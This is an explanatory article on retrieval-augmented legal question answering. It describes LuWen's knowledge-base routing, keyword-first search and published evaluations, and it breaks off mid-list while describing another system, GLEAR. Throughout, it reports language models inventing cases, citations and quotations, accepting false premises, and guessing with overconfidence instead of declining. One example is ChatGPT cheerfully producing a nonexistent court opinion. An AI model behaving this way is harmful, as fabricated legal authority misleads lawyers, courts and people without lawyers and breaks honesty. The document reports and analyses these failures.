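# Retrieval-augmented legal question answering: knowledge-base routing, keyword-first search and the accuracy of answers

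## What goes wrong when a language model answers legal questions, and how is retrieval meant to help?

Legal question answering means replying in ordinary language to a question about the law, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit or whether a court has overruled an old decision. Lawyers and people without lawyers now put many such questions to large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a given text. A model that answers only from what it learned in training gets many legal questions wrong and sometimes cites cases that do not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the language model before it answers. Some systems add a step before the search. LuWen, a Chinese legal model (a language model trained further on legal text) from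 Zhejiang University, first decides which collection a question belongs to.

### Citations from memory

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. American legal writing nearly always follows "Brown v. Board of Education" with "347 U.S. 483 (1954)", so a model trained on enough of it will get that citation right. But the citation of an obscure trial court ruling may appear in the training text only once, or never. The probabilities then spread over many possible numbers, and the model still picks one. Because legal citations follow a rigid pattern (volume, abbreviated name of the law report, page, year), almost any pick looks correct.

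Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models who wrote the majority opinion in various US Supreme Court cases. Meta's Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a celebrated early justice, far too often, and Google's PaLM 2 leaned towards John McLean. When the models lacked the correct name, they gave a plausible one instead.

### Four errors

A wrong legal answer can be wrong in quite different ways, and retrieval does not help equally with all of them.

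The best-known error is inventing a case, statute or quotation. It is also the easiest to catch, because anyone can look up the citation. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit that runs the free case-law site CourtListener, offers a tool that matches the citations in a brief against its database of more than 18 million.

That kind of lookup will not catch a misstated authority, which is a real case or statute that does not say what the answer claims. The only remedy Hicks (2026) offers in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a Free Law Project guide, is to read the case carefully.

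An answer can also accurately describe real law that does not govern the question, because a legislature has repealed it, a later court has overruled it, or it belongs to another jurisdiction. Lawyers identify overruled cases with a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated each earlier one.

The last error is applying the right law incorrectly. Suppose a statute gives three years to sue, counting from the breach of a contract, and the answer quotes it correctly but counts from the day of signing. The citation is correct but the deadline is wrong, and only someone who knows both the law and the facts will notice. Hicks describes a similar error in AI-written briefs, where even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client had no need to give up.

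One filing can contain several of these errors. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one repealed law for *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025. The court fined the lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs.

### From one sanctions order to two thousand decisions

*Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan, made the problem famous. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's counsel pointed this out, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the plaintiff's side to produce the opinions, and they did. In an order of 4 May 2023, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Castel wrote that six appeared to be "bogus judicial decisions with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". The same blog shows that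 ChatGPT readily complied with a request for the court's opinion in the nonexistent *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, in a reply that began "Certainly!" and ended "I hope that helps!"

Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023 found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for failing in their duty to check their filings. They had to pay a $5,000 penalty, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. They also had to write to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion and, according to the court's summary in Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), to their own client.

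Similar cases continued despite the publicity. By late December 2025, Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions about hallucinated content in court cases around the world, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of them were from 2025. Hicks reports that the count had passed 2,000 by November 2026. Most of these involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

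The curve does not show how often AI makes errors, because the database records only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to draft. More use of AI and more suspicious judges would both raise the count even if the models were improving. The database also heavily overrepresents fabrication. Courts rarely sanction lawyers for misapplying a limitation period, for example, because lawyers make that mistake without AI too.

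### How often models are wrong, and how often they guess

To measure an error rate, researchers ask a model questions with known answers and count the wrong answers. Dahl and colleagues did this for American case law in a paper that first appeared in January 2024. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts, balancing the sample across years and regions, and devised fourteen kinds of question about them. They then ran more than 800,000 queries on four models of the time that had no legal database to search: OpenAI's GPT 4 and GPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

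For nine kinds of question, the researchers could check the model's replies against existing records. They had no answer key for the other five, such as questions about a case's central holding (the legal principle it stands for), so they asked each question twice with the model's randomness turned up and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one reply is wrong, but this method misses cases where both replies are wrong and agree, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

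On the questions with an answer key the models were wrong between 58% of the time (GPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2). Performance varied enormously with the question, as the figures for GPT 4, the best of the four, show:

| Question put to GPT 4 | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18% wrong | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
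| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

Two of the better rows overstate the model's ability. Every case in the "real case" test was real, so a model that tended to answer yes would score well. The question about the court included the citation, in which the letters "U.S." identify the Supreme Court.

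The models also accepted false premises. When the researchers asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it never overruled, GPT 4 gave a year 53% of the time and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 almost never did, but this was because it tended to reject any premise, true or false. In one version of the "real case" test, it answered that none of the real cases existed. All four models were also more confident than their accuracy justified. GPT 4 was the most accurate, but it was more overconfident than PaLM 2 or GPT 3.5.

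The 58% error rate comes from randomly chosen cases, many of them obscure. Errors fell steeply for the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions. A lawyer asking about landmark cases would therefore have received fewer wrong answers than that rate suggests, and a tenant asking about a local ruling would probably have received more.

The quotation figures in the table come from prompts that opened with three worked examples. GPT 4's error rate on quotations from appeals court cases was 64% with the examples and 0.1% without them. The model's knowledge of the opinions is unlikely to have differed between the two conditions. Most likely, it declined to quote when it had no examples, which Dahl and colleagues do not count as an error, and the examples led it to guess.

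A model's tendency to guess rather than decline is separate from how much it knows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency in current models with AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test whose current version has 3,000 questions on a broad range of topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

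These percentages can't be compared directly with the 58% from 2024, which counted errors among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The test is also not a legal one, but it does show that guessing has not faded away as models have become more capable. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, and then rose again with the next release. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment closer to legal practice, which gave the same hundred or so legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The newer models still hallucinated, often more than the older ones.

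### Store, search, insert, answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to make a model's answers depend less on its memory. For example, Article 12 of an invented tenancy statute reads, "The lessor shall refund the security to the lessee within thirty days of termination of the lease." A tenant asks, "My landlord won't give back my deposit. What can I do?"

Before the system takes any questions, its builders split the law into passages, often one per statutory article, and index them for searching. Each searchable collection, whether of statutes, cases or document templates, is called a knowledge base.

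When the tenant's question comes in, the system searches the knowledge base and ranks the passages. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare shared words more weight than common ones, so a match on "lessee" counts for more than a match on "shall". Embedding search ranks passages by meaning. A separate model turns the question and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the system looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and compares the directions. A score of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common.

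The system then inserts the best passages into the prompt, next to the tenant's question, generally with an instruction to rely on them and cite them. The model still generates its answer token by token, but the prompt now contains the words "Article 12" and "thirty days", so the model is likely to copy them.

Even with retrieval, the model can still add claims that the retrieved passages neither state nor imply. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval.

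RAG should help with some of the four errors more than others. It should help most with fabricated authorities, since the search gives the model real ones and the system can link to them. It should also make misstated authorities rarer, and readers can at least compare the answer with the retrieved passage. Whether it helps with law that no longer applies depends on the knowledge base. Dahl and colleagues warned that a retrieval system needs some way to tell binding law from law that is outdated or from the wrong jurisdiction. They also distinguished fidelity to the prompt from fidelity to the facts. If the search inserts a repealed article into the prompt, a model that follows the prompt faithfully will misstate the law while citing a genuine source. Even with the right law retrieved, the model still has to apply it to the facts.

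### Two measurements

Researchers evaluate the search separately from the answer, most often by recall at k, which is the share of the relevant texts that appear in the first k results. If three articles bear on the tenant's question and the search ranks them second, fourth and eighth, recall at 5 is two thirds and recall at 10 is 1. Recall does not reflect how much irrelevant material the search also returns, and perfect recall does not guarantee a correct answer.

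An ablation is a test that removes or changes one component of a system and keeps the rest, to measure what that component contributes. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 72 after its builders switch off keyword search, then keyword search added eight correct answers. The result may not hold for other systems or questions. When two kinds of search mostly find the same passages, switching off either one lowers accuracy only slightly, so each looks dispensable even though the system needs one of them.

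### Why law is hard to search

Legal questions often depend on an exact number. Someone who asks about Article 12 needs that article, and Article 21 is useless however similar its subject. Keyword search handles this well if the index keeps the number intact. An embedding represents the overall meaning of a passage, so a single digit may barely affect it.

Ordinary wording has the opposite effect. The tenant's question and the invented Article 12 share no words, because the tenant says "landlord", "deposit" and "give back" where the statute says "lessor", "security" and "refund". A pure keyword search would miss the article. Embedding search is meant for such cases, and it should place the two texts close together if its model has learned that they concern the same thing. Many real questions combine the two difficulties, because a layperson describes events in ordinary words and also cites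 an article number from a friend or a website.

Amendments cause problems for both methods. If the legislature changes "thirty days" to "fourteen days" in Article 12, the old and new versions differ by one word, and any measure of shared words or shared meaning will score them almost identically. The system needs dates attached to the text to identify which version is in force, and someone has to keep those dates current. Larger reforms also move provisions. China's Civil Code replaced nine earlier laws on 1 January 2021, among them the Contract Law, so an article number that was right in 2020 may no longer identify a current provision. The old text still has to be kept, because a dispute over events before an amendment may fall under the earlier version.

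## How does LuWen choose a knowledge base and search it?

LuWen chooses which collections of legal text to search by looking for certain words in the question. It then searches those collections by keyword and by embedding, puts the keyword results first, and passes the question and the texts it finds to a language model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in about a page of *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, their April 2026 technical report. The project is older than the report, since its repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ZhihaiLLM's *wisdomInterrogatory* (2023), has a file from September 2023.

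An invented question illustrates each step: "My employer owes me three months' wages and never gave me a labour contract. Can I claim the money?" The legal provisions, keywords and scores used with it are also invented. The example is in English, but LuWen works in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A Chinese keyword search must first split the text into words, and a mistake there can cause the search to miss a match.

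### The model that writes the answers

LuWen's language model is an adapted version of Baichuan1-7B, a Chinese model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wu and colleagues first continued its original training on another 200 GB of text. A fifth of this was legal text, such as statutes, court rulings, contracts and academic papers. The rest was non-legal text, included so that the model would keep its general abilities.

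They then trained it on 100,000 instructions paired with good responses, 30,000 of them legal. The legal pairs include 7,000 from consultations and 6,000 from exams. To turn court judgments into such pairs, the team gave ChatGPT the facts and the charges and told it to summarise the case, then list the relevant provisions, then state the charges. Many public question-and-answer sets used terms that China's Civil Code had made obsolete, so the team built a dictionary to convert them to the new terms.

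A model trained this way outscored GPT-3.5 on most of the team's tests, but its legal knowledge is still limited to its training data. Retrieval is meant to supply what that data lacks. When a statute changes, someone can update a knowledge base instead of retraining the model.

### Six libraries of keys and values

LuWen has six knowledge bases, which Wu and colleagues call libraries. The last column of this table gives an invented entry for each.

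| Library | Contents | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Constitution, statutes, judicial interpretations (official rules on how courts should apply a statute), regional and administrative regulations | Deadline for paying wages |
| Document templates | Complaints, appeals, court judgments, contracts | Labour contract for new employees |
| Textbooks | Civil law, private international law, environmental law and other fields | The concept of employment |
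| Cases | Criminal and civil cases | Builder recovers wages from subcontractor |
| Bar exam | Questions, options, explanations and answers from 2016 to 2020 | Ranking of creditors in a bankruptcy |
| Common questions | Everyday legal questions with answers | Boss is withholding my salary: where can I complain? |

These materials are hard to search together because they are so different. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), who include five of LuWen's seven authors, point out in *UniLR*, a paper on legal search, that statutory articles are concise and full of legal terms, while cases are long accounts of facts. In the collections they built, the average entry for writing court opinions was about five times as long as the average article.

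LuWen deals with this by storing each item as a key and a value. The key is a short description that the system searches, and the value is the full content that the language model reads. In the table's first entry, the key is "Deadline for paying wages" and the value is the complete text of Article 8 of an invented Wage Payment Act. A long judgment and a short article therefore get keys of similar length, and a short question is easier to compare with a short key than with twenty pages of findings. The builders can also correct a value without changing its key.

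However, embedding search compares the question only with the keys, so it can miss an answer that appears only in a value. Suppose Article 8 also lets a worker claim interest on late wages. Its key mentions only the deadline, so a search about interest may miss it. Search quality therefore depends heavily on who or what wrote the keys, and Wu and colleagues do not explain how they produced them.

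The libraries can also go out of date. The explanations for the 2016 to 2019 exams predate the Civil Code, and some probably rely on laws it replaced. The team's dictionary of old and new terms was for the training data, and they do not mention a similar update of the exam library.

### Routing by shared words

LuWen first routes each question to the relevant knowledge bases, a step called "intent recognition" in the report. To identify the type of knowledge involved, it only compares keywords in the question with keywords in the knowledge bases. It then searches the ones that fit. Wu and colleagues want to keep irrelevant knowledge bases out of the search because these could confuse the model.

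They do not write the rule as a formula. In its simplest form, the system would search library $j$ whenever

$$W(q) \cap V_j \neq \varnothing,$$

where $W(q)$ is the set of words in the question $q$ and $V_j$ is the set of keywords that belong to library $j$. One shared word is enough. A stricter version could require several.

Suppose "wages" is a keyword for the libraries of laws, cases and common questions, and "contract" is a keyword for the document templates. The worker's question contains both words, so LuWen searches these four libraries and skips the textbooks and exams. Searching more than one library is a normal part of the design. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a question about the judgment in a case draws on both the law and case libraries.

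The template library is a poor choice here because the worker mentions a contract to say there isn't one, not to ask for help drafting one. Matching words can't distinguish this question from a request to draft a contract.

A bigger problem arises if the worker describes the same situation without using "wages" or "contract", as in "My boss hasn't given me a penny since March. How do I make him pay up?" If the question contains no other library's keywords either, the rule selects no library and no search is run. Embedding search might well have matched the question with "Boss is withholding my salary", since the two mean nearly the same.

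A misleading match may be harder to notice than no match. Suppose the worker writes, "I made a complaint to my boss about my pay and he laughed." The word "complaint" could lead the system to select only the template library, because that library holds forms for filing complaints in court. The system would then find a form but no law, with no sign of an error.

How often such failures happen depends on where the keywords come from, which Wu and colleagues don't explain. If somebody wrote a short list of legal terms for each library, many questions in ordinary language will match none of them. If every word in every entry counts as a keyword, hardly any question will go unmatched, but most questions will match most libraries, so routing will exclude very little. The library of common questions should help in either case, because its entries resemble what people ask. But if "boss" appears only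 in that library, the system won't search the statutes.

*DeliLaw* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a paper on another Chinese legal system, attributes the unsatisfactory answers of traditional legal search to its lack of semantic understanding of specific questions. LuWen's routing step has the same weakness. One alternative would be a trained classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples what kind of request a question is. It could learn that "hasn't given me a penny" belongs with wage disputes if its examples include such phrases. Another would be to translate the question into legal terms before routing it. This might change the phrase to "unpaid wages", and LuWen's rule would then work.

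Yuan writes in *QBR* that the gap between legal and ordinary language makes legal retrieval very difficult for untrained users, and uses a bank of questions to train better embeddings. In LuWen, better embeddings would help only with questions that get past routing.

### Keyword results first

LuWen runs two searches within the selected libraries. The keyword search matches words in the question with words in the entries. Wu and colleagues do not name its formula, which could be BM25 or something simpler. The embedding search computes the similarity between the question and each key.

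LuWen then places the keyword results ahead of the embedding results, whatever their scores, and drops any embedding result whose similarity is below a threshold. If $K(q)$ is the ranked list of keyword results and $t$ is the threshold, the combined list is

$$R(q) = K(q) \ \text{ followed by } \ \{\, i : \cos(e_q, e_i) \geq t \,\},$$

where $e_q$ is the embedding of the question and $e_i$ is the embedding of key $i$. The second part is presumably in order of similarity.

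In the next table, the threshold is 0.70 and both searches look only at the keys, to keep the example small. Common words such as "my" and "can" do not count as matches. A dash means the keyword search found nothing.

| Key | Library | Keyword score | Similarity | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour contract for new employees | Templates | 5.2 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Deadline for paying wages | Laws | 3.1 | 0.78 | 2 |
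| Builder recovers wages from subcontractor | Cases | 2.8 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Boss is withholding my salary: where can I complain? | Common questions | – | 0.81 | 4 |
| Additional remuneration for staff without a written agreement | Laws | – | 0.74 | 5 |
| Cutting an annual bonus | Common questions | – | 0.58 | Dropped |

The blank contract comes first because it shares the words "labour" and "contract" with the question, though its similarity of 0.41 is the lowest in the table. The entry about bonuses is closer to the question, at 0.58, but the system drops it because it came from the embedding search, and the threshold applies only to those results. Wu and colleagues describe no comparable check on keyword results, so a bad keyword match stays in. The builder's case, at 0.69, is also just under the threshold but stays in because it contains the word "wages".

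One useless text among the five becomes a problem if the system keeps only the first few. Li and colleagues gave the language model three results in their main experiments. If LuWen did the same here, the list would end with the builder's case. The model would receive a contract form but not the article on staff without a written agreement, which is the only law in the table that addresses the missing contract. In a large library, the keyword search could easily fill every place, leaving none for results from the embedding search.

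Wu and colleagues do not say why keywords come first. One plausible reason is that keyword search works well for exact references, such as "Article 8 of the Wage Payment Act". The rule also avoids sorting results by raw scores that are on different scales, such as a keyword score of 5.2 and a similarity of 0.81. Fusion formulas also solve this problem, but keyword-first ordering does so without a formula.

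The order looks sensible when the shared word is an article number or the name of a statute, but it is harder to defend when the word is "contract", which probably appears in thousands of entries. LuWen's rule, as described, is the same for both kinds of match.

### Training the embedding model

A model trained before the system takes any questions computes the similarities in the table. Wu and colleagues trained theirs further by contrastive learning, which uses matching and mismatching pairs of texts. For the matching pairs, they selected real statutes, similar cases and relevant descriptions from books. The mismatching texts were either random or deliberately difficult, with high similarity but the wrong content.

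Training of this kind needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model handled an example and that training tries to reduce. Wu and colleagues state none. The standard loss for contrastive learning, often called InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,k^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,k^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,k_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $q$ is a question, $k^+$ is the matching text, $k_1^-$ to $k_n^-$ are the mismatching texts, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number, and smaller values magnify the differences between similarities. The fraction is the matching text's share of the total, and the loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1.

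In an invented example, the training question is "The factory hasn't paid me for my extra hours" and the matching text is "Remuneration for overtime". The mismatches are a difficult one, "Maximum overtime per month", and two random texts about divorce and trademarks. At first, the similarities are 0.74 for the match, 0.70 for the difficult mismatch, and 0.20 and 0.10 for the random texts. Dividing each similarity by a temperature of 0.1 and taking the exponential gives about 1,636, 1,097, 7 and 3. The match has 60% of the total, and the loss is 0.52. If training raises the match's similarity to 0.85 and lowers the difficult mismatch's to 0.50, the match's share rises to 97% and the loss falls to 0.03.

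The random texts made up less than half a percent of the total at the start, so pushing them further away would have achieved almost nothing. Nearly all of the improvement came from separating two texts about overtime. This is why difficult mismatches are valuable, especially in law, where two provisions can share most of their words but govern different things.

Difficult mismatches also carry a risk, because a text that closely resembles the question may be relevant, and labelling it a mismatch trains the model to avoid a good result. Wu and colleagues do not describe how they distinguished relevant texts from true mismatches. Li and colleagues, who trained their own system on criminal cases, count a text as a match if it has the same criminal charge as the query. Their difficult mismatches are closely related texts from the same part of the legal hierarchy.

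The loss printed by Li and colleagues uses cosine similarity and a temperature in the same way, but its denominator contains only the mismatching texts. For the overtime example, it gives −0.39 before training and −3.43 after. Because this loss does not level off at zero, training keeps pulling the matching text closer as strongly as before, even when the match is already good. The matching text's term may be missing from the denominator deliberately or because of a misprint, and nothing shows that LuWen used the same loss.

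It is also unclear when LuWen's embedding model received this training. SourcePulse's *wisdomInterrogatory by zhihaiLLM*, a third-party summary of the project's software page, lists better retrieval through contrastive learning as future work, but the April 2026 report describes the training as part of the system. Perhaps the software page describes an earlier version.

### One instruction for the model

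In the last step, LuWen combines the question and the texts retrieved from several libraries into a single prompt. Wu and colleagues call this knowledge fusion. Merging two rankings by a formula is also called fusion, but it is a different operation.

The model receives the values because they hold the content it is meant to read. For the unpaid worker, the instruction might be to use the material below, followed by the blank labour contract, Article 8 on the deadline for wages, the builder's case, the common question with its answer, and the article on staff without a written agreement. The worker's question would come last.

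The model should combine the two articles and answer that the worker's wages are overdue under Article 8 and that the lack of a written agreement may justify an additional claim. It also has to ignore the blank contract and take into account that the builder sued a subcontractor, not an ordinary employer, which may make the case a weak comparison. No earlier step has checked any of this. A less careful answer might include advice to sign the contract form, which would not help the worker recover three months' pay.

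LuWen's training tasks included reading from a knowledge base, and 4,000 of its instruction pairs covered legal reading comprehension. Wu and colleagues still acknowledge that the model has a limited ability to understand and integrate the knowledge it receives, and they plan to improve this.

They call the merged prompt a "specialized instruction" but do not give its wording. Li and colleagues outline theirs. For legal question answering, the prompt tells the model to answer based on the given examples, lists three retrieved items and ends with the query. For predicting a criminal charge, it tells the model to choose from several charges and defines each one. The wording can affect the answer. For instance, a model that must choose from the supplied charges cannot answer that none of them fits.

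### Settings that the report omits

Anyone who wanted to rebuild LuWen's search from the report would have to guess several settings:

- **The similarity threshold.** At 0.70, the article on staff without a written agreement stays in the wages example. At 0.75, it disappears.
- **The number of results kept.** The report also does not specify whether a limit applies to each library or to the combined list. A limit for each library would stop the templates from crowding out the laws.
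- **The size of the libraries.** The case library holds "numerous" cases, and the other five have no figures either. A larger library is more likely to contain the right text, but it also offers more chances for a stray keyword match. Li and colleagues list 483 articles, 452 charges, 6,124 entries for writing court opinions and 1,248 for question answering in their collections.
- **The treatment of duplicates.** Both searches find Article 8 in the example. The table counts it once, but a careless system could insert it twice and waste a place.
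- **The response to an empty result.** A question may match no library, or it may match a library in which nothing shares a word with it or passes the threshold. LuWen could then search all the libraries, answer from the model's memory or tell the user that it found nothing. The second option brings back the problem that retrieval is meant to solve, and the user may not know that it has happened.

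The project's public files fill few of these gaps. ZhihaiLLM's *wisdomInterrogatory* repository on Hugging Face holds the language model's weights and settings, but its file list shows no libraries or separate search model. According to SourcePulse, the library data is available from a Chinese file-sharing service, so an outsider may be able to count the entries and read the keys.

Wu and colleagues call retrieval by vector and keyword matching "inadequate" in its current form. They plan a system that automatically trains a search model for each knowledge base. This could improve the similarities in the wages example and perhaps rank the right article higher among the embedding results. The blank contract would still come first unless the keyword-first rule also changed, and LuWen would still need a library to search when asked the question about the penny.

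## What do tests of LuWen show about its retrieval?

LuWen's published scores provide almost no evidence about its retrieval. Wu and colleagues compared LuWen with other models but report no run with the search switched off, and they do not say whether the search was on during the scored tests. Better evidence comes from a study outside the project, *GLEAR* (2026), in which Sun, Tian and colleagues gave LuWen's language model an ordinary embedding search over their own documents. The model's scores rose by an average of about two points out of 100.

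### Five tasks

Two of the five tasks in LuWen's report have an answer key. One is judgment prediction, in which the model reads the facts of a crime and predicts the statute, the charge and the sentence. The other is answering multiple-choice questions from China's judicial examination. People rated the model's free-text answers on the remaining three tasks, which are summarising a court document, answering a question about statutes, and reasoning from the facts of a case to a decision.

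| Task | Test items | LuWen | GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment prediction: statute | 2,490 | 0.35 | 0.22 | – |
| Judgment prediction: charge | 2,490 | 0.31 | 0.12 | – |
| Judgment prediction: sentence | 2,490 | 0.41 | 0.42 | – |
| Judicial examination | 2,108 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |
| Summaries | 50 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 47.9 |
| Statute questions | 50 | 84.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 |
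| Decision reasoning | 40 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 29.2 |

The first four rows show the share of correct answers, so LuWen was wrong most of the time on every task with an answer key. Of the four other models tested, Baichuan2-Chat scored 0.00 on charges and on the exam, which Wu and colleagues attribute to evasive replies. LuWen's lead over it on those two tasks is therefore partly due to LuWen giving answers where Baichuan2-Chat did not.

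The last three rows are ratings. For the statute questions, a rater gave each answer one mark from 1 to 5 for the relevance of the articles it mentioned ($s_4$) and another for how accurately it applied them ($s_5$). The score is

$$Q_2 = \frac{s_4 + s_5}{2 \times 5},$$

which the table shows as a percentage. LuWen's 84.0 therefore means an average mark of about 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the fine-tuned Baichuan and 1.9 for GPT-3.5. The worst possible score is 20, because the lowest mark is 1.

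The score of 84.0 is an average rating, so it doesn't show what share of the answers were correct. The 50 answers would score 84.0 if 40 got full marks and ten got the lowest, or if 40 got four out of five and ten got five. The first system would badly mislead one user in five, while the second would give everyone a decent answer. Wu and colleagues publish only the average, and they don't say who the raters were or whether those raters knew which model had written each answer.

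No one counted fabricated citations either. An invented article should lower an answer's relevance score, but a rater who did not look the article up might well give the answer a four.

A gap of 40 points is too large to attribute to the choice of 50 questions, but LuWen's 4.3-point lead over GPT-3.5 on summaries could be due to chance. If scores typically vary by 20 points from one summary to the next, the difference between two averages of 50 has a standard error of about 4 points.

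### The exam and its possible answer sheet

On the exam, LuWen got about 380 of the 2,108 questions right (18%) and GPT-3.5 about 460. An answer counted only if it matched the key exactly. Random guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time when one option is correct, but about 7% of the time when any combination of options could be correct. The mix of question types is not given, so it is unclear how far LuWen's 18% is from the score expected from guessing.

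LuWen's library of exam questions includes the answers, and LuWen was also trained on exam questions. The report does not give the years of the test questions or describe any check for overlap. If a test question were also in the library, the search could find it with its answer, and the test would measure the ability to look up answers rather than legal knowledge.

The model probably didn't have the answers in its prompt for many of the questions, since it should then have scored much higher than 18%. Perhaps few questions matched entries in the knowledge base, or the search was off. The search may also have been on but failed to find the matching entries, which would be a poor result for a retrieval system.

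The models that LuWen beat are also old. The version of GPT-3.5 dates from June 2023, and the others are from about the same time. *ChJGBench* (November 2026), a test of how well models write Chinese court judgments, includes newer ones. On criminal cases, LuWen scored 0.468 for the charge and 0.393 for the applicable law. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no longer the company's newest model, scored 0.973 and 0.642.

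### Forty points with several possible causes

The fine-tuned Baichuan is the closest thing to a control, because it comes from the same model family as LuWen and was also trained on legal instructions. LuWen scored 40 points higher on the statute questions, but it had gone through further pre-training and may have had access to its search. The fine-tuning may also have differed, since Wu and colleagues describe the baseline as fine-tuned on legal data, whereas most of LuWen's instruction pairs were general.

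They credit the further pre-training, and say that the lead over this baseline confirms its value. That conclusion holds only if the search was off, in which case the 84.0 has nothing to do with retrieval. If the search was on, retrieval could explain some or all of the gain, but the score still wouldn't be evidence that LuWen's retrieval works.

The individual search steps are also untested. No experiment removes the routing, changes the keyword-first order or varies the similarity threshold. The report demonstrates retrieval with only one sample answer and describes the search as "inadequate".

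### What the model knows without a search

There is good reason to take the pre-training explanation seriously. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested 51 models, including LuWen under its other name, Wisdom-Interrogatory, on LawBench, a set of 20 tasks on Chinese law. The prompt contained only an instruction and the question, so the model answered without search.

In one task, each model received the number of a statutory article and had to give its text. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the correct wording appears in the right order, with 100 for a perfect match. LuWen scored 43.05, the highest of the 51 models. The runner-up scored 25.22 and GPT-4 scored 15.38. Baichuan-7B, on which LuWen is built, scored 0.03. The gap between the two exaggerates the effect of LuWen's training, because a model without instruction tuning often fails to do what it is asked. With one worked example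 in the prompt, Baichuan-7B scored 3.88 and LuWen 37.41.

A model that can recite so much statutory text should score well for mentioning relevant articles, even without search. This ability could account for much of LuWen's 84.0. GPT-3.5's 38.0 on the same task is consistent with that explanation, since ChatGPT scored only 15.86 for recitation.

LuWen's memory did not make it a good legal reasoner. It answered 15.4% of LawBench's four-option knowledge questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Badly formatted replies probably lowered this score, because Fei and colleagues marked an answer wrong if they could not extract a single option from it. Across all 20 LawBench tasks, LuWen averaged 31.41, about twice Baichuan-7B's 15.09 but well below GPT-4's 52.35.

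Two LawBench tasks come close to a test of retrieval. In both, the model predicts the prison term in 500 criminal cases, given the charge and the number of the article that applies. The second task also supplies the article's text, as a perfect search would. Predictions closer to the real term score higher. With the text supplied, LuWen's score rose from 80.36 to 81.10, while GPT-4's fell from 82.62 to 81.91.

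Putting the correct law in the prompt hardly changed LuWen's results. The model may have already learned the articles, or it may have been unable to use them. The researchers also put the article at the end of the prompt and cut overlong prompts from the end, so in the longest cases the model may never have received the text. Prison terms are also an odd test of retrieval, because an article usually sets a wide range, and where a sentence falls in that range depends on the facts.

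### The same model with someone else's search

The study by Sun and colleagues is the only one here that compares LuWen's language model with and without search. They downloaded the weights of several Chinese legal models and ran each one alone, with standard RAG, and with their own method, GLEAR. Their standard RAG splits past cases and statutory articles into passages and retrieves up to five of those passages by embedding search.

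GLEAR stores its material as a graph, a network of linked items. The items are cases, statutory articles and earlier questions from users, some of them written by a language model. Questions are linked to the cases and articles that bear on them, cases to similar cases and the articles that apply, and articles to related articles.

Suppose a user asks, "My brother borrowed 50,000 yuan and won't pay it back." GLEAR works as follows:

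1. It finds the 12 earlier questions with the closest embeddings, adds a BM25 score to each one's similarity, and keeps the best five. These might include "My friend won't repay a loan" and "Can I charge a colleague interest?"
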